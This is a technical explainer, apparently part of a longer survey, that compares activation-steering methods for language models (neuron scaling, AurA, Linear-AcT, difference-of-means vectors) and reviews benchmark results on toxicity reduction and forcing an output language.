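Suau and colleagues measured the effect by having the models complete 5,000 prompts and scoring the completions with a toxicity classifier. They compared AurA with zeroing the best detectors. For zeroing, they tried different numbers of neurons and reported the result for the number that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 2.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity change, zeroing | Perplexity change, AurA |
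|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | −0.01 | +0.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | +0.06 | +0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | +1.94 | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | +0.54 | +0.72 |

The paper's headline result comes from Mistral-7B, where AurA reduced toxicity 2.2-fold and raised perplexity by 0.72. Zeroing did better on both measures in that model, reducing toxicity 3.7-fold and raising perplexity by only 0.54. Zeroing also reduced toxicity more than AurA in Llama-2, but it lowered the average score on five common-sense tests from 0.531 to 0.489, while AurA left it at 0.529. The evidence for AurA is much better in Falcon and MPT, where zeroing achieved little. Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral, like Llama-2, has a gated feed-forward layer, but they didn't test whether this explains the difference.

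A further test on MPT-7B shows the benefit of AurA's graded factors. When Suau and colleagues zeroed every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, perplexity rose above 1,000, which means the model had stopped working. The same happened when they multiplied all of these neurons' activations by one common factor, even the best one they could find. With AurA's individual factors, perplexity rose by 0.34. A common factor of 0.5 worked on a smaller set of neurons and reduced toxicity more than AurA (2.3-fold against 1.8-fold), but it raised perplexity by 0.92, and they had to tune both the factor and the number of neurons.

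### Learning the factors

AurA calculates its factors from how neurons respond to toxic text, which is a correlation. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learn the factors from what they do to the output. They scale whole activation vectors instead of single neurons, for example the complete output of a feed-forward layer at one token:

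$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow (1 + \beta s)\,\mathbf{h}$$

Each layer and token position has its own learned number $s$. The researcher sets one $\beta$ for all layers and positions, and changing its sign reverses the edit. With $s = -1$, for example, $\beta = 1$ removes the vector and $\beta = -1$ doubles it. The edit can lengthen, shorten or reverse a vector, but can't otherwise change its direction.

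In one task, Stoehr and colleagues use a prompt that contradicts a fact the model learned in training: "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". A useful edit should make "Berlin" the more likely answer when $\beta = 1$ and "Paris" the more likely answer when $\beta = -1$. They train the numbers $s$ to satisfy three requirements at once.

Effectiveness requires the answer to flip. Let $c$ and $w$ be the model's scores for the correct and wrong answers before it converts them to probabilities, with a plus or minus for the sign of $\beta$. Averaged over prompts, the penalty is

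$$\max(0,\; w^+ - c^+ + \kappa) + \max(0,\; c^- - w^- + \kappa)$$

where $\kappa$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Suppose the margin is 1. If "Berlin" beats "Paris" by 5 to 3 when $\beta = 1$, the first term is zero. If "Paris" then beats "Berlin" by only 4.5 to 4 when $\beta = -1$, the second term is 0.5.

Faithfulness requires the edit to leave everything else unchanged. Its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones. This covers all tokens, including the two answers, so an edit that flips the answer always incurs some penalty. Minimality requires most of the numbers $s$ to be close to zero, and its penalty is the sum of their absolute values.

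For comparison, Stoehr and colleagues trained additive steering vectors for the same locations with the same three requirements. In GPT-2 small, neither method was clearly better at balancing effectiveness and faithfulness, and each supplied about half of the best combinations. Scaling did much better on minimality, with about 85% of the best combinations, partly because it uses only one number per location. For a 19-token prompt in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, scaling needs 19 × 48 = 912 numbers, while a 1,600-entry vector at each location takes 1,459,200.

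The steering vectors often did better than the scaling factors on the training prompts but lost much of that advantage on new ones. When Stoehr and colleagues repeated the training, the vectors also pointed in different directions each time, although the places where they changed the length of the activations were more stable. Many different additions can therefore produce the same answer, and the direction of a learned vector doesn't necessarily correspond to anything in the model. The scaling factors were easier to interpret. When the task was to choose between two names, they strengthened activations that favoured the correct name around layers 15 to 20 and weakened those at the other name.

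Both tasks suit multiplication. In the first, one of the two capitals is in the prompt and the model has learned the other, and in the second, both names are in the prompt. The activations therefore probably already contain something in favour of each answer, and scaling only has to change the relative strength of the two.

### Why multiplication can't switch on a silent neuron

When the prompt is a German question and the answer should be in Japanese, the Japanese neurons may have no positive activation to strengthen. A neuron with an activation of zero stays at zero whatever the factor. In Llama, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation, and a large positive factor makes it more negative. For example, multiplying by 4 turns −0.1 into −0.4. Only a factor of −8 turns −0.1 into 0.8, and it would also turn an activation of 0.5 at another token into −4.

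LAPE makes this problem likely because most of the neurons it selects for Japanese will be inactive on German text. Zeroing works on the German neurons because they are active and the aim is to silence them. Adding the mean gives the Japanese neurons the activation they lack.

Results in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* fit this explanation. One of its edits finds a neuron's highest activation in the current sentence and adds it to the neuron's activation at every token. Another replaces the activation at every token with that highest value. Like multiplication, both edits depend on the neuron's existing activations, so they too change little when the neuron is silent throughout the sentence. The paper measures success by the Language Steering Shift, the share of cases in which an edit raises the target-language answer's log-probability relative to the source-language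 answer's.

With Indonesian sentences and Tamil neurons, both edits succeeded in 1.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-0.5B and in SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B. Zeroing the Tamil neurons succeeded in none, so raising them to their own maximum was barely more effective. Replacing their activations with values from Tamil text succeeded in 100% of cases in both models. The neurons could move the model towards Tamil, but the Indonesian sentences had not activated them enough to provide a useful value.

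The pattern is less clear in other cases. In Gemma2-2B, the edits based on the current sentence succeeded in 46% and 51% of cases for Tamil. For French, which shares an alphabet with Indonesian, they succeeded in at least 95% of cases in all three models, perhaps because some French neurons are active on Indonesian text. But Turkish also uses the Latin alphabet, and it reached only 57% in Qwen.

### Scaling and shifting together

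An edit can use both $m$ and $b$. Rodríguez and colleagues choose them so that activations on one kind of text have the same distribution as activations on another. Their method, Linear-AcT, is based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

For each activation, they collect one average per sentence from source texts and from target texts, and sort both lists. They then pair the lowest source value with the lowest target value, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The sentences don't have to be translations of each other. The factor and shift are those of the straight line that best fits the pairs:

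$$m = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - m\bar{x}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the sorted source and target values, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means. (The paper prints the target values in the denominator of $m$, which doesn't minimise the error it defines and looks like a misprint.)

Suppose the source values are again −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the target values are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. The numerator is 0.36 and the denominator is 0.18, so $m = 2$ and $b = 0.8 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. The edit turns the source values into 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. Adding 0.6 to each source value would instead give 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, which have the right mean but half the spread. If the source values were more spread out than the target values, a shift alone would leave some of them outside the range the model normally produces on target text. Rodríguez and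 colleagues found that the spreads differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B.

The fit also has a weakness, because it comes from sentence averages but the model applies it to single tokens, whose activations usually vary more. An activation of 1.6 at one token would become 3.6, far outside the range of the examples. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore edit only activations within the range they observed when suppressing something such as toxicity, though they edit all activations when inducing a concept.

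They also set the strength differently. In place of an open-ended multiplier for the shift, they use a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the original and the fully edited activation:

$$a \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,(m a + b)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the example's edit becomes $1.5a + 0.2$. There is a natural point to stop increasing $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$, where the activations match the target distribution as well as a straight-line function allows. The strength $\alpha$ used in addition has no such stopping point.

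When several layers are edited, a change in layer 17 affects what reaches layer 28, and may already raise the Japanese neurons there before layer 28's own edit. Language arithmetic doesn't account for this, because it takes its values of $b$ from the unedited model. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the first layer's edit, run the model again with that edit in place, fit the second layer's edit on the new activations, and continue through the model. They report that this works better than fitting all the layers at once.

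In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of edit diagonal because each activation has its own factor and shift, independently of the others. They used it alongside difference-of-means steering in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They used each method at only one strength, so their results don't show which is better.

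The effect of this method in Llama also depends on the edit's location. *Steering by Influence* (Rodríguez et al., 2026) edits the outputs of the matrices $W_3$ and $W_2$. The outputs of $W_3$ are the $u_j$, not the activations $a_j$, so shifting $u_j$ by $b$ adds $b\,a_j w_j$ to the layer's output, which is almost nothing when the neuron is inactive. A shift after $W_2$ goes directly into the residual stream, regardless of which neurons are active.

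## Difference-of-means steering

Difference-of-means steering, or DiffMean, adds the difference between two average activations. To steer towards Japanese, a researcher runs the model on Japanese text and on other text, averages the activations for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar h_{\mathrm{other}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $h$ stands for the activations that the researcher edits. These can be the activations of selected neurons, but most researchers edit the residual stream after one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, $v$ is then a vector of 4,096 numbers.

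### From prompt pairs to averages

DiffMean grew out of a method that needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the residual-stream activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added a multiple of the difference while the model read a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They also built a vector for weddings in GPT-2-XL. When they added it at the best layer, over 90% of the generated texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

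A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also captures accidental differences between them. Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) averages the activation differences over many pairs. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) say in *From Weights to Activations* that this averaging produces more robust vectors.

The average of many differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the calculation doesn't need pairs. A researcher can separately average the activations from any set of Japanese texts and any set of German texts. Researchers usually cite Marks and Tegmark (2023) for this general form. According to Ostermann and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark showed that the difference between two class means captures a causally relevant direction.

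### What the subtraction removes

The average activation on Japanese text includes a lot that has nothing to do with Japanese. Write $c$ for the part common to text in any language, and $s$ for the part specific to one language:

$$v = (c + s_{\mathrm{ja}}) - (c + s_{\mathrm{de}}) = s_{\mathrm{ja}} - s_{\mathrm{de}}$$

Subtracting one average activation from another cancels the part they share. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) showed that removing this shared part improves steering, although not at every layer in GPT-J. The paper subtracts the average over a broad dataset instead of an opposite class, so the method also works for concepts that have no obvious opposite. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) also subtracts a broad average, taken over text similar to GPT-2's training data.

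Adding $v$ adds the average Japanese component and subtracts the average German one. The subtraction is DiffMean's counterpart to the zeroing step in language arithmetic, but it subtracts the same amount at every token, while zeroing removes whatever activation the German neurons have at that token.

Subtraction removes only what the two sets of text share. If the Japanese text came from an encyclopaedia and the German text from internet forums, $v$ would also contain the difference between encyclopaedias and forums.

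Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, measured how much the choice of subtraction matters. They steered three models towards behaviours such as mentioning dogs or using a lot of emoji. To build the dog vector, they used prompts that ask for sentences about dogs, give examples, and break off just before the next mention, as in "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They then compared three vectors:

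- The average activation at the end of these prompts, with nothing subtracted.
- That average minus the average over contrasting prompts, which is ordinary residual-stream DiffMean.
- The average after subtracting, from each prompt's activation, the activation on its last question and unfinished answer alone. This keeps the wording at the end the same but removes everything about dogs.

The table gives the share of answers that showed the behaviour and were still readable.

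| Model | Nothing subtracted | Contrasting prompts subtracted | Matched endings subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

DiffMean was about twice as successful as the plain average in two of the models, and a closer match between the two sets of text improved it a lot further. (These are the best results over many layers and strengths, so all of them are probably higher than a researcher would get with settings chosen in advance.)

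In the same study, vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for a behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with only 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that show the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written.

This may not be a problem for language steering, even though it normally uses averages over running text. Almost every token of a Japanese text comes just before another Japanese token, so the average should include the model's preparation to write more Japanese. Ye and colleagues give a similar explanation for why averages over answers can work for writing styles, but they did not test steering between languages.

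### The shift on a single neuron

The example neuron from the previous section has a mean activation of 0.8 on Japanese text. If its mean on German text is 0.2, neuron-level DiffMean with $\alpha = 1$ adds $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ to each activation. This is the same addition that moved its three activations on the German question to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, centred on the Japanese mean.

The centring is exact only because this question has the same mean as German text in general. On a question with a mean of 0.3, the neuron would end up at 0.9. Like addition, DiffMean overshoots once the model starts writing Japanese, but it raises the neuron's mean to 1.4 instead of 1.6.

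Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that if the activations on both kinds of text follow normal distributions with the same spreads and correlations, adding the difference of means turns one distribution into the other with as little movement as possible. Otherwise the edit also has to rescale the activations, as Linear-AcT does for each one separately.

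Activations may also form clusters, for example if a model represents legal German differently from casual German. A single shift is then a compromise between the clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues calculate a shift for each pair of source and target clusters and blend these shifts, giving more weight to the source clusters closest to the current activation. They report better control than with a single shift.

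Researchers often rescale $v$ to length 1 before adding it to the residual stream, as *CLaS-Bench* does. The strength $\alpha$ is then the distance the edit moves the activations, so $\alpha = 1$ no longer necessarily moves one mean onto the other. If the original difference had a length of 5, that would take $\alpha = 5$.

### Neuron addition as a steering vector

Adding to neurons can be the same edit as adding a vector to the residual stream. When a researcher adds $b_j$ to each neuron $j$ in a selected set $S$ after the gate product, this adds the steering vector $\sum_{j \in S} b_j w_j$ to the residual stream. Turner and colleagues call such vectors "virtual bias terms", because a bias is a constant that a layer adds whatever its input.

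Ordinary addition and neuron-level DiffMean are two choices of $b_j$. With $\mu_j$ for neuron $j$'s mean on text in a given language, they produce the vectors

$$v_{\mathrm{add}} = \sum_{j \in S} \mu_j^{\mathrm{ja}} w_j, \qquad v_{\mathrm{diff}} = \sum_{j \in S} \left(\mu_j^{\mathrm{ja}} - \mu_j^{\mathrm{de}}\right) w_j$$

so that

$$v_{\mathrm{add}} - v_{\mathrm{diff}} = \sum_{j \in S} \mu_j^{\mathrm{de}} w_j$$

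The two edits differ only by the German means of the Japanese neurons. LAPE selects neurons that are mostly inactive on other languages, so many of these means should be close to zero and the two edits should be similar. They should differ more between Swedish and Danish. Neuron-level DiffMean does not shift a neuron that is equally active in both languages, but addition raises it by its full Danish mean.

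Either of the two vectors can be longer. The German mean can be negative, and if it is −0.1, the DiffMean shift is 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 from addition. Smaller shifts can also add up to a longer vector, because output vectors can cancel. If two neurons have opposite output vectors of length 1, adding 0.8 to both activations changes nothing, while adding 0.6 to one and 0.8 to the other leaves a vector of length 0.2.

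If the researcher instead adds before the gate product, the two edits differ by $\sum_{j \in S} \mu_j^{\mathrm{de}} u_j w_j$, which changes from token to token.

A steering vector built from neurons can only combine the output vectors of the neurons in $S$. Gurgurov and colleagues found 681 Chinese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 21 per layer. In a layer with 21 of them, the steering vector must lie in a subspace of at most 21 dimensions, while the residual stream has 4,096.

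Residual-stream DiffMean has no such limit. The stream after layer $L$ is the sum of the token's initial vector $e$ and the outputs of attention, $A_l$, and of the feed-forward layer, $F_l$, in every layer up to $L$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With $\Delta$ for the target-language mean minus the other mean, the DiffMean vector is therefore

$$v_L = \Delta e + \sum_{l \le L} (\Delta A_l + \Delta F_l), \qquad \Delta F_l = \sum_{j=1}^{14336} \Delta(a_j u_j)\,w_j$$

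where the neurons in the second formula are those of layer $l$. The vector includes a term for every neuron in every layer up to $L$, including neurons that LAPE would reject, and also the contributions of attention and of the tokens themselves.

It uses the mean of the product $a_j u_j$, though, while LAPE-based methods usually record the mean of $a_j$. The two means can be very different. The neuron used earlier to compare zeroing with replacement had a mean activation of 0.8 but a mean product of only 0.17, so adding 0.8 after the gate would add almost five times the neuron's average contribution on those tokens.

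Residual-stream DiffMean is less informative about individual neurons because each vector combines contributions from many components. If $v_L$ makes the model answer in Japanese, any of those contributions could be responsible. Steering several consecutive layers also adds some contributions more than once, because $v_{21}$ contains everything in $v_{20}$ plus what layer 21 contributes.

### DiffMean on AxBench

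In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested residual-stream DiffMean on 500 concepts. They compared it with prompting, fine-tuning and several other ways of finding a steering vector, using two layers in each of two open-weight Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they had 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not.

In the detection test, each method was used to detect whether a new text contained the concept. DiffMean takes the dot product of $v$ with the activations at each token, which is higher when the activations point in a similar direction to $v$. The score is the AUROC, as in AurA.

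In the steering test, the model answered general instructions while the researchers steered it towards the concept. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five others.

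| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe (vector trained to detect) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin. DiffMean had the highest detection score, but the differences among DiffMean, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were not statistically significant. Detection was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

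DiffMean's average steering score, 0.239, is low in absolute terms. An answer scores zero if any of its three grades is zero, and at least 1 otherwise, so at least 76% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one grade. With prompting, at least 45% of answers had no zero grades.

The linear probe recognised concepts about as well as DiffMean but steered less than half as well. A direction that separates Japanese from German text may therefore steer poorly when added to the activations, and the only way to find out is to try it.

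Wu and colleagues also compared DiffMean with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. DiffMean won 58.7% of these comparisons according to the paper's results table, but 61.6% according to its text. In both models, DiffMean scored higher at the earlier of the two layers than at the later one, with 0.297 against 0.178 in the smaller model and 0.322 against 0.158 in the larger one. With every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

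The training data may have hurt DiffMean's performance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the texts without it, in response to different instructions. The difference between the two averages therefore includes any difference between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's, as well as the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting also had an advantage because these models had been trained to follow instructions. Nor does the ranking hold for every task. Residual-stream DiffMean beat prompting on *CLaS-Bench*, where the goal is to steer the model toward a particular output language.

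### Comparisons with newer methods

Jørgensen and Hansen later used labelled data to choose and name sparse autoencoder features, and report steering scores on AxBench close to LoRA's, though still below prompting's. That would put these features well above DiffMean's original score. But they filtered out features that looked unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a label, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed their list of concepts beforehand.

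Methods that optimise the edit also tend to do better than subtracting averages. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered models towards the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. For the level "Understand", contrastive activation addition scored 0.752 on AxBench's scale, while two methods that optimise the edit scored 0.907 and 0.950.

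*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that A-PSR beats even prompting on AxBench at layer 20 of both Gemma models. A-PSR edits all layers and learns how strongly to steer at each token, while DiffMean adds the same vector at every token.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion by measuring more side effects. They tested 23 methods, including DiffMean and A-PSR, on the same two Gemma models. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both texts in each training pair in response to the same instruction, which avoids the mismatch in AxBench's data. Besides fluency and relevance, they measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests.

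Every activation-editing method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. In Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR raised the concept grade by 1.30 points but made the other measures worse by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. This is compatible with A-PSR's win on AxBench, which doesn't measure most of these side effects. Methods that train the edit usually offered a better trade-off than those that don't, such as DiffMean.

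Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The methods often steered about as well as in English, but the side effects tended to be worse, with answers that were less fluent and less relevant to the instruction.

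## Forcing an output language: the three methods compared

Gurgurov and colleagues compared addition, replacement and DiffMean on language forcing, which means making a model answer in a chosen language without asking for it in the prompt. They used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions.

### Six questions in 21 languages

The test had six short questions, about how the model was, its name, the year, its favourite colour, the weather and where it came from. Gurgurov and colleagues translated them into 21 languages with Google Translate and tried to force an answer in each language. FastText, a language classifier, identified the language of each answer. The table gives the forcing rate for different numbers of selected neurons, from the 1% with the lowest LAPE scores to the lowest 5%.

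| Edit to target neurons | Source neurons | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | unchanged | 30.54% | 36.62% | 40.66% | 42.67% | 43.31% |
| DiffMean | unchanged | 28.45% | 32.16% | 35.52% | 37.18% | 37.49% |
| Replacement | unchanged | 23.09% | 27.85% | 31.55% | 32.35% | 32.80% |
| Addition | zeroed | 42.29% | 47.99% | 52.34% | 54.65% | 55.40% |
| DiffMean | zeroed | 40.51% | 44.48% | 47.96% | 50.15% | 51.17% |
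| Replacement | zeroed | 35.71% | 38.85% | 42.78% | 42.97% | 42.78% |

Addition had the highest rate in every column, with and without zeroing. It beat DiffMean by 2 to 6 points and replacement by 7 to 13.

Zeroing the source-language neurons mattered about as much as the choice of edit. With 5% of neurons selected, zeroing raised the rate by 12 points for addition, 14 for DiffMean and 10 for replacement. Replacement with zeroing did about as well as addition without it. Selecting more neurons also helped, although replacement with zeroing stopped improving at 3%.

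Even the best combination failed in almost half the cases. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easier targets, while languages that are probably rarer in the training data gave inconsistent results.

The rates also seem to include some very easy cases. Six questions, 21 source languages and 21 target languages make 2,646 combinations, but in 126 of them the question is already in the target language. The percentages in the table match whole numbers of successes out of 2,646 (30.54% is 808, for example), but not out of the 2,520 that remain without the easy cases. If the model got all 126 right, the best rate without them would be about 53%.

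Gurgurov and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and all 2,646 answers come from the same six questions. The rate for any one pair of languages is based on six answers. Addition's lead over replacement is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but a different set of questions might change its lead over DiffMean.

### Which DiffMean this was

Gurgurov and colleagues built the DiffMean vector by subtracting the mean activation for the 20 other languages from the mean for the target language. They don't specify where they added it. They describe the method as widely used, and it usually adds a vector to the residual stream.

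Gurgurov and colleagues almost certainly applied DiffMean only to the neurons LAPE selected, though confirming this would require checking their code. Without zeroing, DiffMean's forcing rate rises from 28.45% to 37.49% across the columns. A residual-stream vector does not depend on how many neurons LAPE selects, so its rate would be the same in every column. If they did use only the selected neurons, their result shows that adding the full mean to a set of neurons forces more answers than adding a difference of means to the same neurons, but it does not test residual-stream DiffMean.

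### Harder pushes and broken answers

The three methods rank in the same order by how far they raise the neurons' activations. While the model writes Japanese, the example neuron from the earlier sections has a mean activation of 1.6 with addition, 1.4 with DiffMean (if its mean over the other languages is 0.2) and 0.8 with replacement.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that addition works best because it disrupts the model's internal representations less. A simpler explanation that fits the same results is that addition pushes the neurons harder. All three edits used a steering strength of 1, so the test can't separate the two explanations. Replacing activations with 1.5 or 2 times the target-language mean would have shown whether replacement works as well when it pushes as hard.

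A harder push may also damage the text, and the forcing rate would not show this. FastText only identifies the language, so an answer that just repeats one German word could count as a success. The few examples in the paper are good answers. Asked in Russian where it was from, the model answered in German that it came from Germany, and asked in French for its name, it introduced itself in Korean as Kim Minsu. The edit seems to have changed the speaker's identity along with the language. But Gurgurov and colleagues did not score the answers for quality or fluency, which they list as a limitation.

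### Stored values against values from the current sentence

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* found that addition did slightly worse than replacement, which seems at first to contradict this result. The paper tested three small models on sentences that end in a fact, such as "Dublin is the capital city of Ireland". Raising the activations of Chinese neurons should make the Chinese word for Ireland more likely relative to the English one.

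The Language Steering Shift compares the log-probabilities of the target-language and source-language answers, so the models did not have to write anything. It counts any relative gain for the target-language answer as a success. For example, a change in the difference (target minus source) from −8 to −7.9 counts, even though the source-language answer is still about 2,700 times as likely. An edit that changed the log-probabilities at random would score about 50%.

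Besides the two edits that use a neuron's maximum in the current sentence, the paper tried replacing activations with stored values from other text in the target language. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over each sentence of a dataset, then used the highest or the median of these averages. The table shows the results for Indonesian sentences, averaged over 14 target languages.

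| Edit to target neurons | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma2-2B | SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with stored maximum | 95.7% | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| Replacement with stored median | 96.3% | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| Replacement with sentence maximum | 69.7% | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| Addition of sentence maximum | 67.6% | 83.5% | 65.8% |
| Zeroing | 43.7% | 45.2% | 43.9% |

(These averages are higher than the ones printed in the paper, which gives 65.08% and 63.06% for the two sentence-maximum edits in Qwen. The paper lists 14 languages but divides their sum by 15. The mistake lowers every average by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ranking.)

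Stored values worked best by a wide margin. Over all the source languages, the stored maximum averaged 92.0% and the stored median 91.0%. The difference between these two was not statistically significant, but both were significantly better than all the other edits.

Adding and replacing can be compared like for like only in the pair that uses the sentence maximum, where replacement scored 1 to 3 points higher. The addition in this pair uses a value that the neuron already reached on the source-language sentence, so it differs from language arithmetic, which adds the neuron's mean on target-language text.

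Replacement can also be expected to do better here, because most Tamil or Thai neurons are inactive on an Indonesian sentence and so should have slightly negative mean activations. If a neuron's mean activation over a sentence is $\bar a$ and its maximum is $M$, addition gives a new mean of $\bar a + M$ and replacement gives $M$, so addition gives the higher mean only when $\bar a$ is positive. For example, if the activations are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, adding the maximum gives −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, with a mean of zero, while replacing each with the maximum gives a mean of 0.1.

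The two studies are therefore compatible. Addition probably raised the neurons' activations more than replacement did in Gurgurov and colleagues' test, and less in this one. The paper's comparison did not include the equivalent of language arithmetic, which would add the stored median to each activation.

The zeroing results are a reason to treat high scores on this measure with caution. Zeroing the English neurons of Gemma2-2B shifted the model towards English in all cases, when it should have made English answers less likely. This is possibly because inactive neurons have slightly negative activations, so setting them to zero raises them. Tamil doesn't fit this explanation, because zeroing the Tamil neurons never shifted any of the models towards Tamil. Malay scored close to 50% with most edits, perhaps because Malay and Indonesian are so similar that raising the neurons for one also favours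 the other.

### CLaS-Bench: 70 questions in 32 languages

*CLaS-Bench* is a much larger test of language forcing, and unlike the two studies above, it also scores the answers. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as how to cope with stress or how to introduce oneself as a medieval knight at a banquet. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions into the other 31 languages. Testing one target language uses every question in all 32 languages, which produces 2,240 answers.

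FastText measures the forcing rate $F$. A second language model, Qwen-3-8B, grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for relevance and coherence while ignoring what language it is in, and the average grade divided by 2 is the output relevance $R$. The Language Steering Score is their harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

The benchmark compares edits with two prompts, one that adds an instruction in English, such as "Respond in German", and one that adds the same instruction in the target language. DiffMean here is the usual residual-stream version. The table gives results for two instruction-tuned models on a scale from 0 to 100.

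| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: forcing | Relevance | Score | Aya-Expanse-8B: forcing | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream DiffMean | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Prompt in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| Prompt in target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 88.9 |

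In Llama, DiffMean did best and both edits beat both prompts. In Aya, which Cohere designed to be multilingual, both prompts beat both edits, and the LAPE neurons did slightly better than DiffMean.

(The average scores for the two models are not quite comparable. Llama's are the harmonic means of the average forcing rate and the average relevance, while Aya's are averages of 32 separate scores. Averaging Llama's 32 scores in the same way gives 81.9 for DiffMean, 77.9 for the neurons, and 63.7 and 65.4 for the prompts.)

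*CLaS-Bench* doesn't specify whether the LAPE scores in its table come from addition or replacement. It defines both, gives a strength of 1 for the reported results, and mentions that zeroing other languages' neurons improved them. The method could therefore be language arithmetic or something close to what Tang and colleagues did. Until someone checks the code, the scores of 80.1 and 84.2 are evidence about steering with selected neurons, but they can't be used to compare addition with replacement.

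### Results for individual languages

In Llama, DiffMean beat the LAPE neurons in 23 of 32 languages, tied in Indonesian and lost in eight, including English, German and Hindi, although the abstract of *CLaS-Bench* describes it as consistently better than all other methods. Danish and Norwegian account for over 40% of DiffMean's total lead. The neurons forced Danish in only 38.2% of cases and Norwegian in 56.9%, but the answers were about as relevant as DiffMean's or slightly more so.

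Shared neurons might explain this, because raising the Danish neurons also raises many Norwegian and Swedish ones, so the model may write in the wrong Scandinavian language. But the same kind of edit forced Danish in 99.7% of cases in Aya, so shared neurons don't always cause this problem, and FastText can clearly recognise good Danish.

DiffMean did badly in Llama for Tibetan (8.5), Maltese (15.6), Georgian (32.9) and Kazakh (42.1). At least one prompt did better than DiffMean in each of these languages, and in Swahili and Slovak. The English prompt scored 80.3 for Georgian.

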